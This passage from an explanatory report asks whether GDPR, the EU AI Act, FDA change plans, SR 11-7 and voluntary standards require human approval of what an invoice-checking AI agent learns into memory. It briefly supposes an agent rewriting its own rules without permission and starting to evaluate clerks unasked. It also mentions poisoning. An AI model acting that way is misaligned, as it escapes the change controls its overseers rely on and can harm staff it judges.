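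The plan should also copy the FDA's requirement to consider combined effects, by limiting the total effect of the rules as well as the effect of each one. If it allowed any rule that affected no more than ten invoices a month, each rule would look harmless, but 50 of them could affect 500 invoices, as many as a whole office receives.

### Personal data in a memory store

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of an AI system's risk category. People can have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in many circumstances, have their data erased. An organisation normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests.

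A plumber who works alone could use these rights against the invoice company. If the agent has stored an old mobile number, the company must correct it. If the agent has noted that the plumber overcharges, that note is also personal data, and the plumber can ask to see it and dispute it. A general rule that emergency repairs can go through without a form isn't personal data, so the GDPR gives nobody a right to have it corrected.

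Adding the right number may not be enough if agents can still retrieve the wrong one. The company also has to find copies of the wrong one in summaries and other derived entries, which ordinary memory systems do badly.

The right to erasure has exceptions. If tax law requires the company to keep the plumber's invoice, the company can do so, but that doesn't automatically justify keeping the same phone number in an agent's notes. The company can redact the number from its audit trail.

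Personal data in a model's weights are harder to deal with. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and that authorities must judge this case by case. A company that trains a model on its clerks' decisions could therefore face an erasure request that it can't satisfy by deleting a line of text.

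The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by machine if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This may give someone a right to human intervention in a particular decision, but the GDPR doesn't require a person to approve the learned rule behind that decision.

### Bank guidance and voluntary standards

US bank supervisors came closer to requiring approval in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The guidance called for validation of material changes to a model and for controls on the model's code, so that only approved people could alter the code and auditors could examine a log of every change. An agent that rewrites its own rules without permission is hard to reconcile with those controls.

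The guidance was written for quantitative models, such as those that estimate loan losses, and it is unclear whether a sentence in an agent's memory would count as part of one. It was also not a statute but supervisory guidance, which supervisors can revise or replace, so a bank should check the latest text before relying on the 2011 wording.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, recommends monitoring systems after deployment and having ways to override them, recover from incidents and manage changes. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from the same year, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems and includes controls for monitoring and event logs. Neither sets specific rules for agents' memory stores.

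More recent publications cover parts of the problem. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning includes poisoning, but it is meant to define terms and describe defences. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard for the Act appeared that month. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. This one covers quality management, and the Act requires a provider's quality system to include procedures for managing modifications. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for logging or human oversight.

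### Which texts require approval

None of these texts contains a general requirement for a person to approve every learned change. The 2011 bank guidance comes closest, because it limits who may alter a model's code.

| Text | Position in December 2026 | Approval of each learned change? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Not yet applicable | No | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
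| AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet applicable | No | People who can monitor, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet applicable | No | Control of feedback loops and protection against attacks |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Little effect yet | No | A new assessment after an unplanned substantial modification |
| FDA change plans | Available to device makers | No, if the change fits the plan | Advance authorisation of changes and their tests |
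| GDPR | In force | No | Correction and erasure of personal data |
| SR 11-7 | Guidance from 2011, may be superseded | Partly | Approved people, logged changes, validation of material changes |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | No | Monitoring, recovery and change management |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | No | Monitoring and event logs |

The GDPR, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 have no rule about approving what an agent learns. The AI Act regulates learning more directly, but it does so through logs, oversight and advance planning.

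### Whether the invoice agent is high-risk

The agent isn't high-risk under the Act, because checking suppliers' invoices against company policy isn't among the uses in Annex III and the agent isn't a safety component of a regulated product. The Act's rules on logs, oversight and feedback loops therefore won't apply to it, even after December 2027. A company in the EU must still take measures to help its staff understand AI, though the amended Act doesn't require it to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Training could sensibly include explaining to clerks that one acceptance can become a rule for 40 offices.

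The agent's risk category could change with its use. Suppose it learns which clerks most often accept invoices without forms, and managers start using its notes to evaluate those clerks. Annex III lists evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply.

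This new use of the agent could make the company the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's obligations. The original vendor would then have to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

Responsibility is less clear if the agent starts evaluating clerks without anyone asking it to. CERRE argues that the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The company can avoid much of this uncertainty by preventing the agent from storing judgements about staff, and by requiring head office's approval before anyone uses the agent's memory for a new purpose.
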